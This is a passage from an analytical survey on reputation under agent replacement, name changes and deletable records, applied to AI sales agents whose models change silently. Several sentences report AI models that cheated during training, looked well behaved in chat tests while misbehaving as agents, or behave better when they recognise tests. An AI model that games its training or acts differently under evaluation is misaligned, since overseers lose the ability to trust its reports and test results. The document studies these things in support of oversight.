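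The incentive to build a reputation survives rare replacement but not frequent replacement. How rare replacement must be depends on whether one wants a guaranteed payoff or only the possibility of trust. In the trust game where one in ten newcomers is honest, the guaranteed payoff is already low at a replacement rate of λ = 0.05, although some equilibria may still support trust at much higher rates.

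### When partners choose the replacement

Sometimes an agent leaves because its partners dismiss it. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models voters who see an incumbent's past results and decide whether to keep or replace the incumbent. Politicians are either good types, who always work hard, or opportunists, who value office but dislike effort. Each voter cares only about how hard the politician will work in the coming term.

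The threat of dismissal can make opportunists work hard if effort is not too burdensome, results are informative and politicians are patient. Suppose holding office is worth 1 per term, the discount factor is 0.9, and results are good 90% of the time after high effort and 30% of the time after low effort. If voters dismiss every incumbent after the first bad result, opportunists work hard as long as high effort reduces their payoff by no more than about 0.74 per term. Above that threshold, no rule for dismissing incumbents can make opportunists work hard in every term. Voters are willing to carry out the threat if they expect an opportunist who survives a bad result to stop working hard.

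Kartik and colleagues show that the long-run outcome is more certain in the second case, when voters cannot keep opportunists working all the time. Every equilibrium then eventually settles on a good politician, who works hard and stays in office permanently. Opportunists sooner or later produce results so poor that voters prefer to try someone new, while each good politician has some chance of building a record strong enough to stay. This may take a long time, and voters may get little effort until then.

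When voters can discipline opportunists, there is an equilibrium in which every politician works hard from the start. In other equilibria, opportunists keep returning to office indefinitely and make no effort. Voters in these equilibria sometimes dismiss an incumbent who is more likely to be good than the average newcomer, because they expect an opportunist with a good record to be lazier than one who has just arrived. Good politicians are therefore dismissed too, and voters never keep one permanently.

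These results apply to equilibria in which voters treat all politicians alike and judge each one only on that politician's dealings with them. They also require the cost of replacing an incumbent to be small. Unlike Phelan's households, the voters know when a new politician has arrived, so they can start again from the newcomer's reputation instead of averaging over two possible incumbents.

### Replacement and announcements of intent

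The agents in these replacement models act without first announcing what they will do. Fudenberg and colleagues' theorem on keeping one's word includes announcements but assumes that the seller's type never changes. None of these results covers both replacement and announcements of intent.

The argument behind that theorem appears to be very sensitive to replacement. In the earlier example, where each action was forced in a tenth of rounds, buyers were certain to believe a promise of high quality once the odds of honesty reached 15 to 1, and each promise kept in a round of distrust raised the odds by at least a fourteenth. If one newcomer in ten is honest, the ceiling on reputation keeps the odds from reaching 15 to 1 when λ exceeds about 0.07. But even at a replacement rate of about 1 in 200, when the odds are near 15 to 1, possible replacement lowers them by as much as a kept promise is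 guaranteed to raise them, so the argument no longer shows that a seller's record will become good enough. If each action is forced in only 1% of rounds, this happens at a replacement rate of about 1 in 20,000.

These limits apply only to a worst-case argument, so sellers may win trust at much higher replacement rates, as they did when opportunists broke half their promises.

Promises about later rounds raise a separate difficulty. At λ = 0.02, there is an 18% chance that an agent who makes a promise will have left within ten rounds. Fudenberg and colleagues define an honest agent as one that does what it has itself announced, and this definition does not say whether an honest successor would keep a predecessor's promise made under the same name.

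## Who keeps the name and the record

In the replacement models, agents could not choose when to give up a name, and nobody could alter a record. Many real agents have more control, and their partners can forget what they did. A plumber with too many complaints can start trading under a new name, a retiring one can sell the business, and an online seller can sometimes get a bad review taken down. Whether a record still gives an agent a reason to behave well depends on how much of this its partners can see.

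### Dropping a bad name

If agents can take a new name without penalty, none of them has to keep a reputation worse than a newcomer's. Some firms do seem to change their names for this reason. McDevitt (2010), in *Names and Reputations*, found that plumbing firms with complaints one standard deviation above the mean were more than twice as likely as the average firm to change their names.

Name changes also damage the reputation of honest newcomers. Suppose half the sellers in a market are honest and keep one name for 50 rounds, while the other half cheat and change names every five rounds. Each cheat uses ten names in the time an honest seller uses one, so only one new name in 11 belongs to an honest seller.

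Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyzed the losses that result when people can easily change names. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. A fixed share of players leaves each round, and newcomers replace them. Anyone can look up everything a name has ever done, but a player can take a new name at any time.

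If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had misbehaved in the previous round. When players can change names freely, a cheat can earn a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer. The population could deter this by agreeing that a single defection ends cooperation for everybody, but people make mistakes. If 1,000 players each defect by mistake in 1% of rounds, only about one round in 23,000 will have no defection.

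The remaining option is to make newcomers pay dues. They cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect on them. Suppose a tenth of the players are new each round, and established players defect in 58% of their meetings with newcomers. An established player who cheats another gains 1. With probability 0.9 it is still around in the next round, now as a newcomer. It then loses 2 if an established player defects on it, or misses the chance to gain 1 if it meets another newcomer. The expected loss is

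0.9 × 0.58 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 1,

which is just enough to deter cheating.

An honest newcomer earns about −0.05 in its first round, compared with 1 under full cooperation. On average it recovers about half of this loss by collecting dues from later arrivals, but a player who leaves after one round recovers nothing.

| Share of players who are new each round | Meetings in which established players defect on newcomers | Newcomer's average payoff in its first round | Average payoff per round for all players |
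|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 58% | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 69% | −0.11 | 0.89 |

Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than one in which established players defect on newcomers. In any equilibrium, established players must do enough better than newcomers that they don't want to start again under a new name. Defecting on newcomers creates this gap with the least waste, because part of what the newcomer loses goes to the established player. Having newcomers start with small stakes would waste more.

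Real markets have similar customs. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who shipped to established buyers at once but waited for a newcomer's check to clear, and online card traders who expected the person without a reputation to send their card first.

A newcomer cannot avoid the worse terms given to newcomers by promising to behave well, because a cheat returning under a new name would make the same promises. A probation period based on kept promises may not work either if partners see only whether a seller kept its word, because the cheat could complete it by promising low quality and delivering it. Partners would need to see which promises were expensive to keep.

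### Entry fees and permanent identifiers

A fee for each new name can replace the dues. *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral 2005) gives a simple version in which a seller must spend money on advertising before buyers will trust a new name. The advertising doesn't have to inform anyone, as long as it is expensive. In the trust game, a seller that breaks its word gains 1 now and pays the fee again next round, so the fee must be at least 1/δ to deter this, or about 1.11 at δ = 0.9. A seller that expects to stay will pay the fee, because being trusted in every round is worth 10. A seller that wants to make only one sale would earn 1, which is less than the fee, so it stays out.

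Fees also work badly when some people are much richer than others. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, a tenth of the players leave each round, and money matters 100 times less to the rich than to the poor. The fee would have to be about 111 to stop the rich from cheating and starting again. Poor players can expect to gain at most 10 from taking part, so they would not join.

Friedman and Resnick prefer to solve this with an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given market or forum. Nobody has to use one, but people who don't are signaling that they may want to disappear, so others refuse to cooperate with them.

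An issuer can limit each person to one pseudonym without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. In a paper version of the scheme, an applicant puts a letter with her new pseudonym into an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The issuer checks that she hasn't applied before and signs the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter. She can then prove that the pseudonym is her only one, although the issuer has never seen it. Encryption can do the same electronically. The scheme relies on each applicant already having one real identity that is hard to duplicate.

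### Selling a good name

An owner about to retire has no further use for a good reputation unless the name can be sold, and gains 1 by supplying low quality in the last round. If the name can be sold and a failure in that round would lower its price by more than 1, the owner does better to supply high quality. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002), owners close to retirement have as much reason to work hard as young ones.

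Names have a price because customers can't see who owns them. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) shows that when changes of ownership are hidden, there is always an active market for names. If nobody sold names, a name with a good record would still belong to the seller who earned it, so customers would pay extra for its services and a newcomer would profit by buying it.

Tadelis also found that no equilibrium exists in which only good sellers buy good names. A simplified example suggests why. Suppose good sellers provide good service 90% of the time and bad ones 30%, and customers pay a price equal to the chance of good service. Each owner works for two rounds. If only good sellers bought names with long good records, customers would pay the buyer of such a name 0.9 in both rounds, even after a failure, because they would attribute the failure to bad luck.

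Now suppose a third of the sellers who start with new names are good.

| | Good seller | Bad seller |
|---|---|---|
| Two-round income with a bought name | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Two-round income with a new name | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| Gain from buying | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The bad seller would bid more for a good record, because a good seller can earn one. Mailath and Samuelson give a similar explanation of why inept firms buy high reputations.

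Tadelis found that letting customers see every sale of a name can reduce the total benefit to buyers and sellers, because the market for names can collapse and retiring owners then lose the incentives it gave them. Later models give more favorable results for visible sales. In Deb (2012), *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, customers continue to trust a reputable name after they see it change hands, and competent firms can set themselves apart through the names they buy. *Observable Reputation Trading* has an equilibrium in which good new owners buy from good old ones and keep their most valuable customers. However, Filipovich (2000) examined several economies in which trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse. The effects seem to depend largely on what kind of owner customers expect to buy a name.

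None of these models is about announcements, but the same question arises for a name with a record of kept promises. In the earlier example where opportunists keep their word half the time, an honest new seller spends two rounds without trust and gets −1 instead of 1 in each. A name that buyers already trust would therefore be worth about 4 to it. The name would be worth only 2 to an opportunist who plans to break the first promise, so the honest seller would outbid it. If breaking one large promise were worth 10, the opportunist would outbid the honest seller. Partners who cannot see when a name is sold should therefore be most careful about an old name when it makes an unusually large promise. If they can see the date of the sale, they can judge the new owner mainly by the promises it has made since.

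### Deleting bad entries

Sellers sometimes pay or threaten to sue dissatisfied customers to get online reviews removed. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models how reputation works when a seller can delete entries from its record cheaply. An honest seller in this model always supplies high quality and never deletes anything. An opportunistic seller chooses its quality each round and then whether to delete that round's entry. Buyers see the remaining entries, but not how many are missing or how long the seller has been in business.

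If deleting an entry in the trust game costs the seller 0.2, buyers would never trust a seller they knew was an opportunist. Even with the best possible record, the seller would do better to supply low quality and delete the entry than to pay 1 to supply high quality, so no record could make buyers expect high quality.

If the seller may be honest, the length of its record begins to matter. An opportunist that deletes its failures has fewer entries than an honest seller of the same age, so buyers trust long records more. This gives an opportunist a reason to supply high quality for a while. But the reward is surprisingly small. When an opportunist is free to delete and has a sufficiently long expected life, Pei shows that its average payoff in every equilibrium is at most

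(1 − δ) × cost of deletion ÷ δ.

At δ = 0.95 this is about 0.01, compared with a commitment payoff of 1. The result holds even if nearly all sellers are honest.

Suppose first that opportunists always delete their failures. At δ = 0.95, an opportunist will pay for high quality only if one more good entry adds at least 2.1 percentage points to the chance that buyers trust the seller. That chance cannot exceed 100%, so an opportunist never collects more than 47 good entries. Honest sellers who stay long enough have many more. Short records therefore come mostly from opportunists, even in a market where 90% of sellers are honest.

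| Average number of rounds a seller stays | Honest share of sellers with fewer than 48 entries | Highest possible average chance of high quality from these sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 5% |

(The overall discount factor, which includes the chance that the seller leaves, stays at 0.95 in each row.)

When sellers stay for 1,000 rounds on average, those with short records are well below the 60% trust threshold, so buyers would refuse to deal with them and opportunists would have no reason to build a record. This can be avoided only if some opportunists supply low quality at the start and leave the bad entry in place. They are then no longer among the sellers with clean records, so buyers can trust the others a little more.

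An opportunist that does this gets one round's profit and then nothing. It must find this at least as good as cheating and deleting in every round, which is possible only if the profit is tiny. If t is the chance that buyers trust a seller with no record, the condition is

(1 − δ) × 2t ≥ 2t − 0.2,

so t is at most about 0.105. An honest seller with the same costs also averages no more than 0.01, because an opportunist could have copied it. Buyers would eventually trust the honest seller completely, but at δ = 0.95 the rounds after the 47th carry only 9% of the weight. Without deletion, buyers would have trusted this seller from the first round and it would have earned 1.

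Hiding part of the record doesn't solve the problem. Pei considers honest sellers who show only some of their entries, such as the last few, and finds that a long-lived opportunist then earns no more than if nobody showed any record. That limit is still close to 0 if fewer than 60% of sellers are honest. If more are honest, buyers trust everyone, and opportunists earn 1.8 by cheating and deleting the entry in every round.

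As suggestive evidence of deletion, Pei cites a finding that 99.3% of eBay reviews were positive although many customers were dissatisfied. But Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay users may have hesitated to leave negative feedback because they feared getting some in return.

Buyers could catch deletions if they knew the seller's age, because an honest seller has one entry for every round. They could also catch them if the entries had numbers that nobody could change. Similarly, if each announcement gets a number and goes on a public list when the agent makes it, partners will notice when one is missing.

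Without such a list, a record of kept promises is probably even weaker evidence of honesty than the record in Pei's model. A long record in that model is a sign of honesty because an opportunist gives up one unit of payoff for each good entry, but an opportunist can lengthen a record of kept promises without giving up anything.

### Partners with short memories

A record can also lose its bad entries because they are old. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2023), each buyer sees only how many times the seller chose high and low effort in the last K rounds, not the order. Buyers don't know how long the seller has been active, and they think the seller may be a committed type.

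Pei's model avoids the cycle of abuse and recovery in Liu and Skrzypacz's model, described earlier, by assuming that effort costs the seller more when buyers don't trust the seller. If effort costs 1.5 without trust and 1 with it, a seller willing to pay 1.5 to win back trust would rather have paid 1 to keep it. (The full proof also accounts for later rounds.) A seller therefore abandons a clean visible record at most once, and buyers who see such a record can be almost sure of high effort. A patient seller can secure its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even if buyers remember only one round.

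In Liu and Skrzypacz's model, cheating is more tempting when buyers trust the seller more, so repeatedly building trust and then exploiting it can be worthwhile. Buyers also see the exact order of the seller's recent actions.

A longer memory can hurt Pei's buyers. Suppose buyers remember the last K rounds and the seller makes low effort once every K rounds. Each buyer then sees one lapse and knows that the seller isn't the committed type, but can't tell whether the next lapse is due now. The chance that it is due is 1/K. With a trust threshold of 0.6, buyers still trust the seller if K is at least 3, so the seller goes unpunished.

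| Rounds buyers can see | Lapses they tolerate | Seller's average payoff | Buyers' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.40 | 0 |

Pei proves that buyers do nearly as well as possible in all equilibria only if K, the number of past rounds each buyer can see, is below a certain cutoff. When K is larger, more buyers see each lapse, but each learns less from it about the present round. In this example, buyers who knew the order of the seller's past actions could stay away exactly when the next lapse was due.

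The favorable result for very short memories doesn't seem to carry over to promises, because it relies on trust being expensive to win back. Suppose buyers believe a promise of high quality unless the seller has broken its word in the last K rounds. A seller that breaks a promise earns 2, then announces and delivers low quality for K rounds at a payoff of 0, and its record is clean again. Keeping every promise earns 1 per round, so honesty is at least as good only if

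1 + δ + … + δᴷ ≥ 2.

If buyers remember only one round (K = 1), they cannot keep an opportunist honest for any δ below 1, however patient it is. Keeping it honest requires δ of at least 0.62 with K = 2 and at least 0.54 with K = 3, close to the 0.5 needed when buyers never forget. But if buyers see only the number of broken promises, a memory of three rounds or more may again lead them to tolerate a seller that breaks its word at regular intervals. Also showing them the order of kept and broken promises would let them use the longer memory without this problem.

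## Retraining and replacing AI agents

A shop may order for years from a wholesaler's AI sales agent that keeps the same name while its software changes several times. In the replacement models, λ was the chance per round that a newly drawn agent had taken over. For AI agents, λ depends on decisions by the developer that trains the model and the operator that deploys it, and the shop may not hear about those decisions.

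### What can change under one name

An AI agent combines a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with instructions, tools and the developer's settings for running the model. Any of these can change while the agent's name stays the same. The first two examples in the table come from *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a study of how long tests of commercial models remain valid. The other three are hypothetical.

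| What changes | Who usually decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Filters and settings | Developer | In July 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and the same weights |
| Instructions | Operator | The wholesaler tells its agent to put profit ahead of delivery dates |
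| Tools | Operator | The agent loses access to the system it uses to reserve stock |
| Operator | Owner of the name | The wholesaler sells the business, including the agent |

A change of tools can make even an honest agent break its word, because it may no longer be able to do what it promised.

Changes to what surrounds a model can matter as much as changes to its weights. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis et al., 2026) compared long conversations with GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website and through the programming interface (API) that businesses use. OpenAI presents the two as the same or nearly the same model. Harmful behavior, such as encouraging delusions, was nearly twice as intense through the API, while the model referred users to help 40 times as often on the website.

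Keeping a model's weights the same does not keep its settings the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a Claude model under an identifier that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. At a low-effort setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June but in none of the later runs. One component of the measured bias halved, while another stayed exactly the same.

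### Measured changes between versions

Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew attention to such changes in 2023 by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). This measure counts code as a failure if it doesn't run exactly as delivered, so a change in formatting could lower it even if GPT-4's programming skill stayed the same. Chance probably doesn't explain so large a drop. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the same version again, its answers differed in only 2.8% and 7.0% of cases.

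Facchini had models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. One dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 took the same test in September 2025 and September 2026, with 5,400 requests each time. Its preference for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French over white American names disappeared. The overall pattern of preferences differed significantly between the two dates, although no single preference changed significantly under the strictest statistical test. A repeat five weeks later detected no change.

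Newer models from the same developers also favored founders from elite universities, but not always in the same way. The preference appeared in all 16 runs, which covered models from five developers. DeepSeek's older model mainly gave these founders more money, while its successor mainly funded them more often, and the gap in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points.

In October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues repeated an August test of GPT-5, using the same API model name. Harmful behavior had been about ten times as common as helpful behavior in August, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts, and Kaplan points out that OpenAI can direct this name to updated versions of the model. GPT-4o's results barely changed over the same two months.

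The evidence for silent changes to dated model versions is less clear. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated GPT-4o version to evaluate other agents. A measure of its influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation, but a technical fault could also produce exact zeros.

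Behavior sometimes changes little between versions of a model. Facchini cites a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 showed largely the same managerial decision biases.

An update can also affect honesty when the developer is trying to change something else. Kaplan describes work by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

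These studies measure bias, coding and conversation, and do not test whether agents keep promises. None of the game experiments described here replaces a player's model mid-game. In the ten-round games of Shi and colleagues, for instance, each player ran on the same model throughout. Whether partners would notice a swap, and how they would respond, therefore remains a matter of theory.

### A replacement rate from a release calendar

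Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) appeared on 24 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) followed 60 days later, on 22 September. Suppose the wholesaler always runs its agent on the newest Opus model, and the shop knows only that the model changes about every 60 days. We can treat this as a 1/60 chance of replacement each day. Suppose also that 10% of new models are honest, an assumption carried over from earlier examples and not an estimate for any real model.

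Even if the shop was certain at its last order that the agent was honest, it has to allow for the possibility that the agent has been replaced since then. After n days, the chance of at least one replacement is 1 − (59/60)ⁿ. Substituting this for λ in the reputation formula gives the highest reputation the agent can have at the next order.

A new model usually resembles the one before it, because the same developer often trains both with similar data and methods. In the last two columns, a new model has the same type as its predecessor with probability 0.5 or 0.8. Otherwise, its type is drawn afresh, with a 10% chance of being honest.

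| Time between orders | Chance of a new model | Highest reputation, no resemblance | Type copied half the time | Type copied 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | 0.985 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| 7 days | 11% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 30 days | 40% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 90 days | 78% | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.77 |

If opportunists always break their promises, the shop will trust the agent only when the agent's reputation is at least 0.6. If a new model's type is unrelated to its predecessor's, the agent's reputation can just reach 0.6 when the shop orders every month, but not when it orders every quarter. If new models copy their predecessor's type 80% of the time, the shop can trust the agent in both cases.

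A bad reputation also lasts longer when new models resemble their predecessors. A month after a betrayal, the chance that the agent is now honest is about 0.04 if each new model is a fresh draw, and about 0.01 if 80% of new models copy their predecessor.

Facchini's results suggest that resemblance is common, but they show why two types are too few. For example, a new model might keep 55% of its promises where the old one kept 95%. Both keep most of their promises, but the new one is below the trust threshold of 60%.

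The sixty-day gap is between just two releases, but other recent gaps are similar. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model's successor followed on 9 November, 69 days later. Google redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash 56 days after releasing it.

But a new release does not always replace the old model. Operators could still use the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 in autumn 2026, and OpenAI had scheduled that version's shutdown for January 2027. Models in one product line may also stay in use after a release in another. After the release of Fable 5.2, Anthropic still recommended Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026). If the wholesaler changed models about once a year, the highest reputation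 without resemblance would be 0.93 for monthly orders and 0.80 for quarterly ones.

### Updates that partners cannot see

The calculation assumes that the shop cannot see when the agent is updated, just as the public cannot see changes of government in Phelan's model. Anthropic announced both Opus releases, so a shop that knew which model the wholesaler used could do better. It could keep its full trust in an honest agent until 21 September and reset that trust the next day, to 0.1 if a new model's type is unrelated to its predecessor's, or to 0.82 if new models copy their predecessor's type 80% of the time. The shop would then be like the voters in Kartik and colleagues' model, who know when a new politician has taken office.

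The shop will usually know less than this. Developers announce changes to their own customers, who need not pass the news on. Facchini examined the documents of five developers and a hosting company and found that notice of a model's retirement ranged from six months to none. Any changes they disclosed were announced on a website, not in the model's responses. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

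Outsiders can detect some silent changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 access points from ten providers every hour for more than four months, recording the probabilities each model gave to possible next words. It flagged 37 likely changes, or roughly one per access point every 20 months. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be more stable. The method counts only large shifts, and a shift in word probabilities need not affect honesty. It also requires direct access to the model, which the shop does not have.

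### One update for every copy

In the economists' models, each name changes hands independently. If 1,000 wholesalers each had a 1/60 chance of replacing their agent on a given day, about 17 would do so on a typical day. If they all run the same AI model and adopt each update immediately, no agents change on most days, but all 1,000 change when an update comes out. A shop can protect itself against independent replacements by buying from several wholesalers, but this doesn't help if they all use the same model.

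Shared models also let partners learn much faster. If opportunists keep their word half the time, ten kept promises raise a reputation from 0.1 to 0.99. A shop that orders every quarter would need two and a half years to see ten promises, and the model would probably have changed many times by then. If shops pool their records, they may see ten on the first day after an update.

This works only if the copies have similar instructions and face similar situations, because a model that does what it announced in one kind of situation may not do so in another.

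### Updates that respond to the record

In most of the replacement models, an agent leaves at random, whatever its record, but developers often replace an AI model because of how it has behaved. Kirgis and colleagues found that on the ChatGPT website, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behavior as GPT-4o. They note that the improvement followed intense public criticism and several lawsuits, and suggest that harmful behavior depends partly on company policy. Anthropic likewise broadened its tests for Opus 5.5 to include scenarios modeled on real incidents. It reports that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or that go beyond its instructions.

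If developers fix bad models, partners should forgive sooner. In the calendar example, an agent that has just broken a promise has a reputation of about 0.04 a month later. If the developer replaces the model within a month in 80% of such cases, and half of these replacements are honest, the reputation is instead 0.4. If opportunists keep half their promises, the chance of high quality is then 0.7, and the shop will trust the agent at its next monthly order.

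But if a developer loses only one month of trust whenever its model cheats, it has little reason to prevent cheating before release. Similarly, the government in Phelan's model would confiscate again if households forgave it immediately. Partners can forgive a repaired model more safely if the repair is expensive for the developer.

A developer may also improve an agent's record without fixing the underlying behavior. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues with a model that had learned to cheat during training. Further safety training on chat-style questions made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Similarly, an update made after complaints about broken delivery promises might make an agent more reliable only about delivery.

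Replacement can also favor dishonesty. An operator that cares only about this month's profit might replace an agent that keeps expensive promises with one that breaks them. Tewolde and colleagues note that selecting agents for high payoffs tends to produce defectors when each encounter is a single round. Such selection had the opposite effect in their repeated games, where partners could respond to earlier behavior. So whether replacement improves honesty depends partly on how much a bad record harms the people who choose the next model.

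### The developer as the long-lived player

Like a company that outlives its agents, a developer remains through every update and may earn money from all its models. Its patience can support honest behavior in those models if it is harmed when they break promises and can train or test them well enough to prevent them from doing so.

Suppose a developer controls 1,000 copies and collects all their payoffs in the trust game. If one copy breaks a promise, the developer gains 1. If every partner hears of this and stops trusting every copy, the developer loses 1,000 in each later round. The prospect of that loss deters an isolated betrayal even at a discount factor of 0.01. But if all the copies break their promises at once, the developer gains 1,000 immediately, and deterring this requires a discount factor of 0.5, the same as for a single seller. A shared reputation is therefore much better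 at preventing occasional cheating than at preventing a final, coordinated betrayal.

Real developers do not collect all these payoffs. The wholesaler keeps the profit from a broken delivery promise, while the developer receives a fee for the model. If shops judge a model by its average record across 1,000 operators, a wholesaler whose agent breaks every promise raises the overall rate of broken promises by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so the wholesaler bears little of the loss. Shops therefore need to keep a record for each operator as well as for each model.

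Developers also announce their plans, such as how much notice they will give before retiring a model. Facchini could compare the stated notice with the actual notice in two cases. OpenAI and Mistral had each stated a period of six months for that type of model, but each gave about three. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. Although two cases are few, they show that partners can judge developers by whether they do what they announced.

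A developer's past models also help partners estimate how likely the next one is to be honest. Suppose partners initially consider every possible share of honest models equally likely, and then find that four of a developer's five models were honest. Their estimate for the next one is (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 0.71. Using this estimate instead of 0.1 in the calendar example raises the highest reputation for monthly orders from 0.64 to 0.89, even if successive models do not otherwise resemble each other.

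### Version-stamped records and agent identifiers

A record of which model made each promise, and which is making the current one, solves part of the problem. In the earlier case where new models do not resemble their predecessors and opportunists always break their promises, the shop was certain at its last order that the agent was honest. It gains 2 if it trusts an honest agent and loses 3 if it trusts an opportunist.

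| Time between orders | Shop's average payoff without version stamps | With version stamps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.22 | 1.21 |
| 90 days | 0 | 0.44 |

Without stamps, the monthly shop always trusts the agent and is cheated 36% of the time, while the quarterly shop never trusts it. With stamps, both shops trust the agent only when its model is unchanged. The stamps let a shop avoid orders on which it would probably lose, but they do not make agents more honest.

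Facchini recommends including the model's version in every response. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader identifier that could also link to test results, certificates and past incidents. Each identifier would belong to one instance of a system, roughly one chat session. A session is usually too short for an instance to build a reputation, but the identifier could link to incidents involving the same user, the same version or all versions of the system. A shop could then combine evidence about the wholesaler with evidence about the model.

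An identifier is useful only if the shop can verify it. Chan and colleagues consider three kinds of attack: altering an identifier in transit, forging one in another organization's name, and attaching a genuine one to a different instance. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can help with the first two, and methods for tying an identifier to a particular output can help with the third. The shop still has to trust whoever issued the identifier. A wholesaler could also truthfully identify its model without disclosing new instructions to break promises.

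Agents may also operate without identifiers. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments and would let agents without identifiers keep using services, perhaps with tighter limits on financial transactions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper by Chan and colleagues, suggests that partners could demand more information as agents take on more complex roles. If enough partners refused to deal with unidentified agents, operators would have a reason to identify theirs.

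Version stamps miss changes in settings, such as the one that stopped the Claude model from reasoning before it answered. A useful stamp would therefore also include the date, the main settings and some sign that the operator's instructions had changed. However, if every small change started a new record, no record would grow long enough to be useful. Developers could also escape a bad record by releasing a new version, much as people can when new pseudonyms are easy to get. Partners can limit both problems by carrying over part of the old reputation, and a larger part the more closely past versions resembled each other.

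### Retesting and discounting old evidence

Partners or independent testers can also check a new version directly. If an agent keeps all 30 test promises, they can be 95% confident that it breaks such promises less than 10% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 promises without a failure.

Testers should also compare individual cases, not just averages. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring how often consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request. Suppose the old version keeps its promises on small orders and breaks them on large ones, and the new version does the reverse. If half the test orders are large, both versions break 50% of their promises, but their outcomes differ on 100% of the orders. Testers cannot rely on checking only the cases that seem risky, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*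 (2026) found no single signal that reliably predicts which cases will get worse.

Kaplan's experiments show how a test can miss a change in a model. He trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested their behavior on other questions. One model could reason before answering, and when it did, its answers showed no detectable change until more than three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. When its reasoning was turned off, its behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share increased. An update that shortened a model's reasoning to save money might therefore expose a tendency that earlier tests had missed, although Kaplan did not test this with a commercial update.

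Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off and measuring different tendencies separately, since an overall score can hide a change in one of them. He also compares two samples from the same model to see how much the results vary by chance. These precautions do not solve the problem of a model that recognizes tests and behaves better in them. For such a model, promises made in real dealings are better evidence than test results.

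The wholesaler is usually in a better position to run tests than the shop. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that operators run automatic checks on updates before adopting them and block any that fail. This protects the shop only if the wholesaler checks for broken promises to other businesses, and an opportunistic wholesaler has no reason to do so.

A partner that cannot identify versions or run tests can still give less weight to older evidence. If the model changes every 60 days on average and successive versions do not resemble each other, a promise kept 41 days ago should count for half as much as one kept today. If new models copy their predecessor's type 80% of the time, the weight of a kept promise should take about 208 days to halve.

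Discounting by age is a poor substitute for knowing the version. The day after an unseen update, the shop would still give 85% weight to a promise the old model made ten days earlier. If the model had not changed for a year, the shop would have discarded most of a record that was still relevant.

### Liability

Legal liability for broken promises would give agents' owners a reason to prevent breaches even when the agents' partners have short memories. In the trust game, the seller gains 1 by breaking its promise. If buyers can prove a breach and collect damages in one case out of four, damages of more than 4 would make breaches unprofitable on average. The promise would then no longer be cheap talk, because the seller might have to pay for breaking it.

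The incentive works best if the party that pays could have prevented the breach. If the wholesaler told its agent to make false promises, making the developer pay would let the wholesaler keep its profit. But if the developer changed the model without notice, the wholesaler may have had no chance to prevent the breach. Facchini finds that organizations using commercial models are often in this position, since they are accountable for systems that the developer can change.

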